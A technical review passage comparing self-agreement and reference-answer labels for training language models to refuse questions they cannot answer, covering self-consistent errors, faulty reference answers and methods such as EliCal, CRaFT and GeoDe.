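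Using a wider mix of training questions looks more promising than changing the label. Cho and colleagues greatly improved the transfer of correctness probes by combining several datasets, and Bhatnagar and colleagues got stable results on all four of their datasets by training on them together. Both results come from detectors, so they don't show that a mixture would prevent over-refusal in a tuned model. Reference-free labels make such mixtures easier to build, since a developer can add any user question without writing a reference answer. Ni and colleagues found that teaching a model self-agreement before using correctness labels helped on unfamiliar MMLU questions.

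## Which questions does each kind of label mark wrongly?

A label from self-agreement is wrong when the model's samples agree on an answer that doesn't match the reference, unless the reference itself is wrong. A label from the reference answer may only reflect luck if the samples disagree but the one the developers checked is right.

### Wrong answers that the model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* has the most detailed measurements of self-consistent errors. It compares a model's greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counts as a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples match its meaning.

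The researchers counted these errors on TriviaQA and SciQ for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models get larger, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors, so labels from self-agreement miss a growing share of wrong answers.

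The researchers then tested how well several detectors could tell right answers from each kind of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance), averaged over the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
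| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on scattered ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the samples for a self-consistent error agree and its entropy is therefore close to zero. Some right answers come with one or two samples that disagree, which gives them higher entropy than these errors, so the score can fall below chance.

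The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative. Average token probability, which Asaria and colleagues used for their reference-free labels, was barely better than chance on self-consistent errors, so a developer can't avoid the problem by switching from sampling to token probability.

The definition also requires more agreement than most labelling rules do. If 14 of the 15 samples agree on a wrong answer, the error counts as scattered, but a semantic entropy threshold of 0.5 would still mark the question "answer". Labels from self-agreement therefore miss more wrong answers than the count of self-consistent errors includes.

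### What training does with a repeated mistake

When a reference-free label turns a repeated "Sydney" into a training target, fine-tuning makes every alternative less probable, including "Canberra" and "I don't know".

The direct damage is probably small, because the training target is an answer the model already gives. The training loss for a target is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02, so this example hardly changes the model. If the target were a refusal with a probability of 0.001, the loss would be 6.9 and the example would change the model much more.

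The greater harm from the wrong label is therefore the missed correction. A correctness label would have taught the model to refuse this question, and perhaps similar ones. The reference-free label instead adds one more example of answering whenever the samples agree. That is usually a good policy, but nothing in the training data shows the model where that policy fails.

### Why models repeat mistakes

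*Too Consistent to Detect* does not establish the causes, but suggests that models may pick up common misconceptions from their training data or biases from later training. There is some evidence for both.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, so models have probably read many confident versions of the wrong answers. Cho and colleagues measured semantic entropy on this dataset and found an average of 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. Both averages are below 0.25, the lowest threshold that Tjandra and colleagues tried. The AUROC was 0.58, so self-agreement was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

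Post-training, the stage that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant, also seems to matter a great deal. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after this stage on about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They called an answer near-certain if its average token probability was at least 95%. The next table is calculated from their counts.

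| Model | Near-certain answers that were wrong, before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 23% |

After post-training, the models gave near-certain wrong answers to between 2.5% and 9.3% of all questions. When Huang and colleagues sampled answers to these questions ten more times at a temperature of 0.7, the models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of them.

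The chat format explains only part of the increase. Given the same bare prompt, three post-trained models still gave 4 to 14 times as many near-certain wrong answers as the original models. In one Llama model, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the choice of words, and training on human preferences then widened the gap between the model's top answer and the alternatives. In Mistral-7B, limiting the growth of that gap produced up to 35% fewer near-certain errors than standard preference training.

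Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it. The 0.51 probably covers only near-certain answers, since they describe repeated sampling only for the near-certain errors. Phillips and colleagues measured semantic entropy over whole datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA.

These results make the early comparisons of labels harder to interpret. The LLaMA models in the *R-Tuning* experiments had not been through this kind of post-training, so self-agreement may have predicted their mistakes better than it predicts those of the chat models that developers usually start from now.

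Written reasoning before the answer has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. Each model's weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training could not affect the comparison. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. For example, if five answers are wrong and four of those agree, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.6.

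This probability rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and dataset, typically by about 0.13. On one set of difficult science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. So on the questions a model still finds hard, reasoning makes agreement a worse sign that an answer is right, but it doesn't necessarily increase the total number of repeated mistakes. The datasets covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and the effect on factual questions could differ.

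More samples are unlikely to help. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, put each question to five newer open models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, in four separate runs of 32 samples. For each run, they used the other three to estimate which wrong answers the model tended to give, then simulated 32 independent samples with those tendencies. The simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers. Each model had a stable tendency to make particular mistakes, and new samples would mostly show the same tendency.

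Larger commercial models make such mistakes too. Althoubi cites an audit by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When the multiple-choice options were shuffled, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of that agreement came from their order.

### How much a correctness label can teach

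A correctness label marks every self-consistent error "refuse" if the reference answer is right. That helps on new questions only if the model can distinguish such errors from its right answers. The correctness probes in the first table suggest it can only partly do this, since they averaged 0.81 on self-consistent errors even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

A refusal-tuned model has the same difficulty because it also has to decide from its own internal state. When that state is nearly the same for a mistake the model repeats as for a right answer, training has to either let the model answer both questions or make it refuse both and lose the right answer.

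Huang and colleagues compared confident right and wrong answers inside Mistral-7B by reading off the word that each layer would have predicted. Both kinds of answer emerged only in the last layers, and the earlier predictions gave no sign that an answer would be wrong. A probe can use other information in the hidden states, however, and 0.81 is well above chance. Correctness labels therefore contain useful information about repeated mistakes that self-agreement lacks, but a model can learn only part of it. This may be one reason the comparisons at matched coverage found such small differences.

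### A second model as a check

Different models often make different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B to only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A developer without reference answers could therefore mark a question "answer" only if the model's samples agree and a second model gives the same answer.

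Suppose the samples agree on an answer to each of 100 questions, and 85 of those answers are right and 15 wrong. If the second model repeats 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the rule marks 68 right answers and one or two wrong ones "answer", and marks the other 17 right answers "refuse". The rule reduces the number of wrong answers in the training targets but may teach the model to refuse too often, especially if the second model is weaker than the first.

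Several studies have built detectors that combine a model's disagreement with itself and its disagreement with other models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. They measured how much less similar answers from different models were than repeated answers from one model. When the model agreed with itself, this gap was larger for wrong answers. Adding the gap to the usual measure of self-disagreement improved decisions about when to abstain. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that a simple weighted average of disagreement within one model and disagreement with a second model came close to the best performance possible from those two signals.

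Both methods need the other models to generate answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute. It gives the first model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable the answer is under the second model. The first model has to answer only once, and the second doesn't have to generate any text.

The choice of second model matters. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested four second models by combining a probe on each one's hidden states with a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states. The probes learned from correctness labels, so the test shows which models add information, not how well a reference-free check would work. The Qwen2.5-7B probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ.

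| Second model | AUROC with both probes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.879 |

At each size, the Llama model helped more than the Qwen model, which belongs to the same family as the model being checked. Both large models helped more than either small one, but a developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter model might just use its answers as reference answers.

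Other measurements of shared mistakes look much less encouraging than 9.6%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice leaderboards. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite its finding that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for related models and for more accurate ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

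The figures are partly compatible because their denominators differ. The 60% and 87% count only questions that the compared models got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right. If Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on a third of those questions, it would have repeated Qwen's answer on about 29% of the ones it missed. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so two models are more likely to pick the same one. A second model is probably a better check on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, but it can't expose a misconception that both models learned from similar data.

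### Lucky and unlucky answers

For questions with scattered samples, the correctness label depends partly on chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If the developers draw one answer and compare it with the reference, they will label the question "answer" 40% of the time and "refuse" 60% of the time. If they labeled the question twice this way, the two labels would differ 48% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses.

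Ten draws make the label more stable, by an amount that depends on the rule. The next table gives the probability of an "answer" label under three rules, assuming independent draws.

| Chance that each answer is right | One draw, right | Ten draws, at least six right | Ten draws, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (a random guess among four options) | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 17% | under 0.1% |
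| 60% | 60% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.8% | 35% |

With the six-of-ten rule, the question that the model gets right 40% of the time is labelled "answer" only one time in six. Requiring just five right answers would raise that to 37%, hardly better than a single draw, because 40% is close to the cut-off. The strictest rule, which Cheng and colleagues used, almost never labels a lucky guess "answer", but it also gives a "refuse" label to about two thirds of the questions that the model gets right 90% of the time.

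Self-agreement gives a much steadier label in this example. With ten samples and a semantic entropy threshold of 0.5, the question gets an "answer" label only if at least nine samples agree. Even if all the model's wrong answers are the same, this happens only 5% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the samples agree on the wrong answer.

Labels based on the greedy answer don't have this randomness, because the model gives essentially the same answer each time. But a small difference in probability can still decide the label. If a model gives Canberra 40%, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 25%, the greedy answer will usually be Canberra and the label "answer". If Canberra stays at 40% but Sydney has 45% and Melbourne 15%, the label is "refuse", although the model is just as likely to say "Canberra" when sampled.

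Whether "answer" is the wrong label for such a question depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, "refuse" is the better label for the 40% question if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but "answer" is better if a wrong answer loses only half as many.

Random label errors also matter less when there are many similar questions. If a model is trained on a thousand questions that it gets right 40% of the time, about 400 will have an answer as the target and 600 a refusal. The model can still learn that refusal is the more common target. Random errors average out less in smaller training sets, such as the 700 questions used by Asaria and colleagues or the 2,000 per dataset used by Tjandra and colleagues. Self-consistent errors don't average out, because the reference-free label is wrong in the same direction every time.

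### Faulty reference answers

Correctness labels also go wrong when the reference answer is incomplete, outdated or false, or when the model's answer is wrongly compared with it. For example, PopQA includes the question "Who is the author of Rage?" and lists only Lisa Unger as the answer, but *Co-LMLM* (2026) points out that at least five books have that title. A model that consistently names the author of a different *Rage* gets the label "refuse" for an answer that is arguably right.

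Labels from reference answers most often go wrong by rejecting a right answer because the dataset doesn't list its wording. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people judge 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They found 493 right answers that an exact comparison with the references had rejected. Half meant the same as a reference answer but were worded differently. Another 21% answered questions with several acceptable answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as a year in place of a full date. The remaining 14% or so mostly involved ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

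Refusal studies often use a more lenient check, which accepts any response that contains the reference answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared this check with human judgements of several chatbots' answers. For GPT-4, the check disagreed with people on 17.5% of the Natural Questions and 8.9% of the TriviaQA questions, and nearly all of the disagreements were right answers that the check marked wrong. It rejected about 22% of GPT-4's right answers on Natural Questions and 9% on TriviaQA. Because nearly all of the errors are of this kind, labels from this check would teach a model to refuse too often.

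Adding more aliases to the reference answers helps, but automatic lists also introduce errors. *What's in a Name?* (2021) added alternative names from a database to the references in three datasets and checked 50 of the new training examples from each. Most of the examples checked from Natural Questions and TriviaQA were correct, but about a third of those from SQuAD were wrong.

Some reference answers are wrong because the correct answer has changed since they were written. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, identified questions whose answers can change over time and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. About 10% of the questions in Natural Questions were of this kind, and a quarter of those had an outdated reference, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. The share of outdated references was 0.8% in TriviaQA and 7% in TruthfulQA. The search was right only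 about 90% of the time, so the true shares could be somewhat lower or higher.

| Fault | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from GPT-4 that string matching rejected (Wang and colleagues) | 9% | 22% |
| Questions removed by hand because the answer changes or is plainly wrong (Wang and colleagues) | 3% | 16% |
| Questions with an outdated reference in 2025 (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.8% | 2.5% |

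Natural Questions has more faults of every kind, partly because it consists of real searches, which often leave out context. The report on the *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) cites earlier work that found some ambiguity in about half of the dataset's questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a newer and popular test of factual knowledge, also contained incorrect labels, which were one reason Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *SimpleQA Verified*.

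A language model judge avoids many of the problems with wording, but it can't correct a wrong reference answer. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, GPT-4 still rejected 137 of the 493 right answers. Judges also vary in quality. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that its judge disagreed with a human only once in 300 checks. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) found more disagreements when it compared a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human marking on 455 TriviaQA questions, even after people had removed the ambiguous and outdated ones.

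| Model answering | Wrong, according to the judge | Wrong, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 36.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 4.4% |

The judge was too strict with all four models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number of extra answers it marked wrong was small compared with the number of real errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least two fifths of the answers it marked wrong were right. As models improve, a growing share of the "refuse" labels therefore comes from faulty checks, unless the checks improve too.

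These faults occur mostly on questions where a model's samples agree, because a model usually repeats an answer it has learned. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 70 questions, of which 60 are right and 10 are self-consistent errors. If the check rejects 9% of the right answers, it adds about five false errors to the ten real ones, so a third of the apparent self-consistent errors are actually right answers. If it rejects 22%, more than half are. For these wrongly rejected answers, the reference-free label is correct, and the correctness label would train the model to refuse facts it has learned. A developer who has reference answers can find many of the faulty ones by hand-checking only the questions where the samples agree with each other but not with the reference.

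## How many reference answers are enough to correct self-agreement labels?

A developer can use self-agreement to label a large set of questions, then use a few reference answers to correct what the model learns from those labels. In the largest experiment of this kind, Ni and colleagues used about 568,000 questions and found that 1,000 reference answers did nearly as well as one for every question. Their method, EliCal (for "elicitation-then-calibration"), predicts how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. It produces refusals only once a developer sets a probability threshold below which the model won't answer.

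### Self-agreement first, correctness second

Ni and colleagues argue that correctness labels normally teach a model both to express its confidence as a number and to match that number to how often it is right. Self-agreement can teach the first skill without reference answers, so reference answers are needed mainly for the second.

The training questions come from HonestyBench, a collection the researchers built. It combines Natural Questions, TriviaQA and ParaRel with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts. For each question, the model gave one greedy answer and 20 samples at a temperature of 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged which samples agreed with the greedy answer and which were correct.

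EliCal adds LoRA modules and a "confidence head", a linear function that turns the hidden state at the last word of the question into a single number, so it estimates confidence before the model answers. In the first stage of training, the head learns to predict the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer, using all the questions. Training then continues on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, with the share of samples that are correct as the target. If the greedy answer and 18 of 20 samples name Sydney as Australia's capital, and the other two samples name Canberra, the target is 0.9 in the first stage and 0.1 in the second.

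The researchers compared EliCal with heads trained on only one kind of label. They tested on about 38,000 new questions from the same five datasets and 33,000 from five others. The table gives AUROC times 100, so chance is 50. The in-domain score is before the slash and the out-of-domain score is after it.

| Model | Self-agreement only | 1,000 correctness labels only | Self-agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels | All correctness labels |
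|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 69.7 | 73.4 / 77.3 | 84.4 / 84.5 | 86.2 / 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 / 69.1 | 74.5 / 76.3 | 83.3 / 82.8 | 85.8 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.3 / 72.9 | 79.3 / 79.6 | 84.4 / 84.0 | 87.0 / 86.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.0 / 74.9 | 74.9 / 74.9 | 79.5 / 79.5 | 83.3 / 81.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the combination beats 1,000 correctness labels alone by 11 points in domain and 7 points out of domain. Ni and colleagues describe its score as about 98% of what the full set of labels achieves. That figure slightly overstates the benefit, because a head that guessed at random would already get 58% of the full score. The combination achieves about 95% of the full set's gain over chance in domain and 96% out of domain.

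The 1,000 reference answers cover only 0.18% of the training questions, so they can't have helped much by correcting individual labels. The head must have learned something general from them about when agreement is misleading.

The benefit varies between models. On Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 correctness labels do much better on their own, and adding self-agreement raises the in-domain score by only 5 points. On Llama-3-8B, the combination is only about 2 points better than measuring self-agreement directly with 20 samples per test question, which needs no reference answers but takes more compute for each user question. On TriviaQA, the direct measurement scores 90.4 for this model, compared with 85.1 for the combination and 86.0 for a head trained on every correctness label.

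Sampling 20 answers to every training question means generating more than 11 million answers, but far fewer would probably be enough. With only two samples per question for Qwen2.5-7B, the combination scored 84.4 in domain and 84.8 out of domain, as good as with 20. Two samples give a crude estimate of agreement on any one question, but the errors average out over half a million questions.

### Where self-agreement needs the most correction

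The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the five in-domain datasets first.

| Test dataset | Self-agreement only | 1,000 correctness labels only | Both | All correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 77.9 | 72.2 | 82.4 | 84.9 |
| TriviaQA | 86.2 | 68.8 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| HotpotQA | 77.3 | 74.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.4 | 76.2 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
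| ParaRel | 62.1 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| SQuAD | 60.7 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| WebQuestions | 76.6 | 71.5 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 74.8 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| MuSiQue | 66.6 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| PopQA | 74.6 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 |

Self-agreement does better than 1,000 correctness labels on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and especially TriviaQA. It is close to chance on 2WikiMultihopQA and weak on ParaRel. Measuring agreement directly with 20 samples does hardly any better on these two datasets (55.4 and 62.9), so the head isn't the cause of the weak results.

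Ni and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the form of the questions probably matters. Many 2WikiMultihopQA questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two films came out first. A model biased towards one option may give it in every sample even when it is wrong, while a model that switches between the two will still be right about half the time. Both patterns make agreement a less reliable sign of correctness.

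Templates may also help the correctness labels. PopQA and much of 2WikiMultihopQA use question templates, as ParaRel does, so a few hundred examples may be enough to learn which types of question the model gets wrong. TriviaQA has fewer such patterns. Consistent with this explanation, comparing the words of the samples instead of their meaning raised the AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA from 55.4 to 67.8 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 90.2 to 75.0. The words may have helped on 2WikiMultihopQA by showing what type of question the model was answering.

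However, the 1,000 labels weren't split evenly across the datasets. A random draw from HonestyBench would include about 295 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and 236 from ParaRel, but only about 154 from TriviaQA. Correctness labels may have done better on the first two partly because the head was trained on more questions from those datasets. A developer who mainly cares about trivia could use all 1,000 labels on trivia questions and would probably get a better result than 68.8.

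PopQA also has a large effect on the out-of-domain average because it supplies 43% of the test questions. If all five out-of-domain datasets counted equally, 1,000 correctness labels would beat self-agreement by 2.5 points instead of 7.7.

These out-of-domain tests are fairly mild, since most of the datasets draw on Wikipedia and all ask for free-form answers. Ni and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. A head trained on all the correctness labels did worse there than one that had learned self-agreement first, even though both had seen the same reference answers. They conclude that learning the model's own signals helps a head generalise, but the extra stage of training may also have helped.

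### From a confidence score to a refusal

A threshold depends on the values of the scores as well as on how they rank the questions. For example, a threshold of 0.5 works as intended only if the model is right about half the time on questions that score 0.5.

Self-agreement scores are often too high. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on self-agreement alone, the average gap between the head's confidence and the model's accuracy was 13 percentage points in domain and 24 out of domain. Adding 1,000 correctness labels cut the gaps to 5 and 6 points. Training on those labels alone gave gaps of 15 and 12 points. Reference answers therefore help a developer set a sensible threshold as well as rank the questions.

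The experiment used more reference answers than the 1,000 labels. Ni and colleagues used the in-domain test set to choose which version of each trained head to keep, so the in-domain results may be slightly too high. To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions of correctness, they chose a threshold for each dataset using 20% of its test questions, which took about 400 reference answers for WebQuestions and 2,850 for PopQA.

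A developer could use fewer reference answers, but the estimate would be less precise. If the model answers 100 labelled questions and gets 20 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its hallucination rate is 20% plus or minus about 8 percentage points. With 400 answered questions and the same error rate, the margin is about 4 points. A few hundred reference answers are therefore enough to set a rough threshold for one kind of question, but not to guarantee a precise limit on the hallucination rate.

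EliCal also doesn't train the model to say "I don't know". A developer could use its scores to label new questions "answer" or "refuse" and then do ordinary refusal tuning, but Ni and colleagues did not test this.

### Wrong answers at zero entropy

Phillips and colleagues combined the two signals more simply, with a logistic regression that merges semantic entropy from ten samples and the output of a correctness probe into one risk score. For each model and dataset, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing the threshold and 150 for testing. They did not train any model to refuse, so the experiment only shows what reference answers add to self-agreement as a signal for when to abstain.

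The case for merging them comes from questions on which all ten samples agree. The researchers' plot of Qwen3-4B's TriviaQA answers shows many with zero entropy, both right and wrong. No entropy threshold can separate answers with the same score. Suppose 400 answers have zero entropy and 60 are wrong. The strictest threshold that lets the model answer anything then gives a hallucination rate of 15%, and the only way to lower it is to refuse all 400. The correctness probe gave the zero-entropy answers a range of scores and rated many of the wrong ones as riskier, so it can help a developer lower the rate without refusing them all.

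The next table shows the AUROC of three reference-free signals before and after adding the correctness probe, averaged over the four models, on TriviaQA, BioASQ and the medical questions (MedicalQA).

| Signal | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Entropy probe | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

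On all three datasets, the probe improves the two signals that need no sampling at test time. It adds little to semantic entropy, and the combination beat semantic entropy alone in only five of twelve model-dataset pairs. Phillips and colleagues name MedicalQA as the clearest exception to the benefit of combining, but their detailed results show that the average AUROC also fell slightly on BioASQ.

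The effect of adding the probe depends strongly on the model. On TriviaQA, it raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.86 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.82 to 0.80 for Ministral 8B.

The researchers also set thresholds to meet target hallucination rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the rates on test questions missed them. On TriviaQA, the average miss fell from 8 percentage points with semantic entropy to 5 with the combination. It rose from 11 to 16 on BioASQ and from 41 to 49 on MedicalQA. These figures are rough because there were only 150 test questions and the model answered fewer than that.

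Phillips and colleagues suggest that MedicalQA is too hard for the probe. The models got only 17% to 23% of its questions right, so the 700 training questions included at most about 165 right answers to learn from. Another factor may have been that the researchers fitted the logistic regression, which sets the probe's weight in the combined score, on the same questions they had used to train the probe. A probe looks more accurate on those questions than it is. The researchers acknowledge this bias but call it mild. It may not have been mild for Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.77, the probe 0.57 and the combination 0.63, probably because the combination gave the probe too much weight. Holding back some of the 700 questions to fit the combination would avoid this bias without any more reference answers.

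### Sorting by correctness and certainty together

A developer who already has reference answers can use self-agreement to decide which correctness labels to keep. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2024) argues that correctness labels cause over-refusal because nearly identical questions get opposite labels. If a model knows one country's capital and narrowly misses another's, the two questions may have very similar hidden states, but the model is trained to answer one and refuse the other. It may then learn to refuse both.

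The CRaFT method samples ten answers per question and scores each question on correctness and certainty. Correctness is the share of samples that match the reference answer. Certainty is the average similarity of the samples' embeddings, a measure of self-agreement. CRaFT keeps the most certain of the questions above a correctness threshold as "answer" examples and the least certain of those below it as "refuse" examples.

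This rule tends to discard the questions on which correctness labels and reference-free labels disagree. A question that counts as right despite scattered samples is too uncertain for the "answer" set, and a question on which the model repeats the same wrong answer is too certain for the "refuse" set. Reference answers therefore keep the repeated wrong answer "Sydney" from becoming a training target, but the model doesn't learn to refuse the question.

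CRaFT also removes some "refuse" examples because fine-tuning can change what a model gets right. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, correctness rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. CRaFT drops these questions because training the model to refuse them would penalise it for answers it was about to get right. The problem seems smaller for open questions. On TriviaQA, the share was between 12% and 23%, depending on how many questions they used for the first fine-tuning.

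The researchers scored the models with a "truthful helpfulness score" (THS), which is the share of right answers minus a penalty times the share of wrong answers. The penalty is the ratio of right to wrong answers before tuning, so the untuned model always scores 0. For Llama-3-8B, the penalty is about 2 on both datasets below.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA: right | wrong | THS | MMLU: right | wrong | THS |
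|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0 | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0 |
| Correctness labels | 45.4% | 13.2% | 18.8 | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 |
| Correctness and certainty | 49.1% | 18.0% | 12.8 | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2 |
| Full CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 21.5 | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 |

Adding certainty alone helped on MMLU but hurt on TriviaQA. Across two models and four datasets, it improved the THS in six of eight comparisons, and both failures came with Llama-3-8B on open-ended questions. Full CRaFT beat correctness labels in all eight comparisons.

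CRaFT scored higher mostly by giving fewer wrong answers, not by reducing over-refusal. It gave fewer right answers than training on plain correctness labels in seven of the eight comparisons. The THS favors this caution because it penalizes wrong answers heavily. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one, the three trained versions in the table are within 1.5 points of each other on each dataset, and on TriviaQA the untrained model scores higher than all three. All versions also trained on four refusals for every answer, which probably made them cautious regardless of the sorting rule. Later work such as *GRAIT* (2025) tries to limit over-refusal by selecting training questions with gradients, which describe how an example would change the model's weights.

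*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how many reference answers sorting requires. They trained a correctness probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used it to sort the remaining training questions. Their own method, GeoDe, then keeps only the quarter the probe is most certain about. The table gives F1_rel, the combined score for answering and refusing, for Qwen3-8B.

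| How the questions were sorted | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of one answer (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Correctness, keeping only questions with ten right or ten wrong samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Probe, all questions | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Probe, most certain quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |

The unfiltered probe did about as well as labelling every question for correctness. Across two models, four test datasets and two versions of the probe, its F1_rel was 0.35 points higher on average, and it won seven of sixteen comparisons and tied one. So 10,000 labelled questions were enough to sort a much larger set about as usefully as reference answers did. The experiment didn't save any reference answers, though, because they still served as the targets for the "answer" questions. To save them, a developer would have to use the model's own answers as targets instead.

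Dropping doubtful questions brought a further small gain. When An, Lou and colleagues kept half of the questions instead of a quarter, the TriviaQA score fell to 75.6, barely above R-Tuning's. Keeping only one in sixteen lowered it to 68.1, because too little training data remained.

### Where to spend a small labelling budget

Ni and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions at random. Choosing them deliberately, which is called active learning, might achieve more. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its experiments concern rewards for reasoning, not refusal, but the problem is similar. Without reference answers, the model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer, so training can reinforce its mistakes.

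The researchers could look up the reference answer for 20% of the training questions. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three Qwen3 models.

| Questions given a reference answer | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, with the most scattered answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
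| 20%, with the lowest token probability | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 20%, chosen by the researchers' method (CARE) | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Using reference answers to label the 20% of questions on which the model was least certain worked no better than labelling a random 20%, and neither clearly beat using no reference answers. This is probably because the other 80% still included wrong majority answers, which training kept reinforcing.

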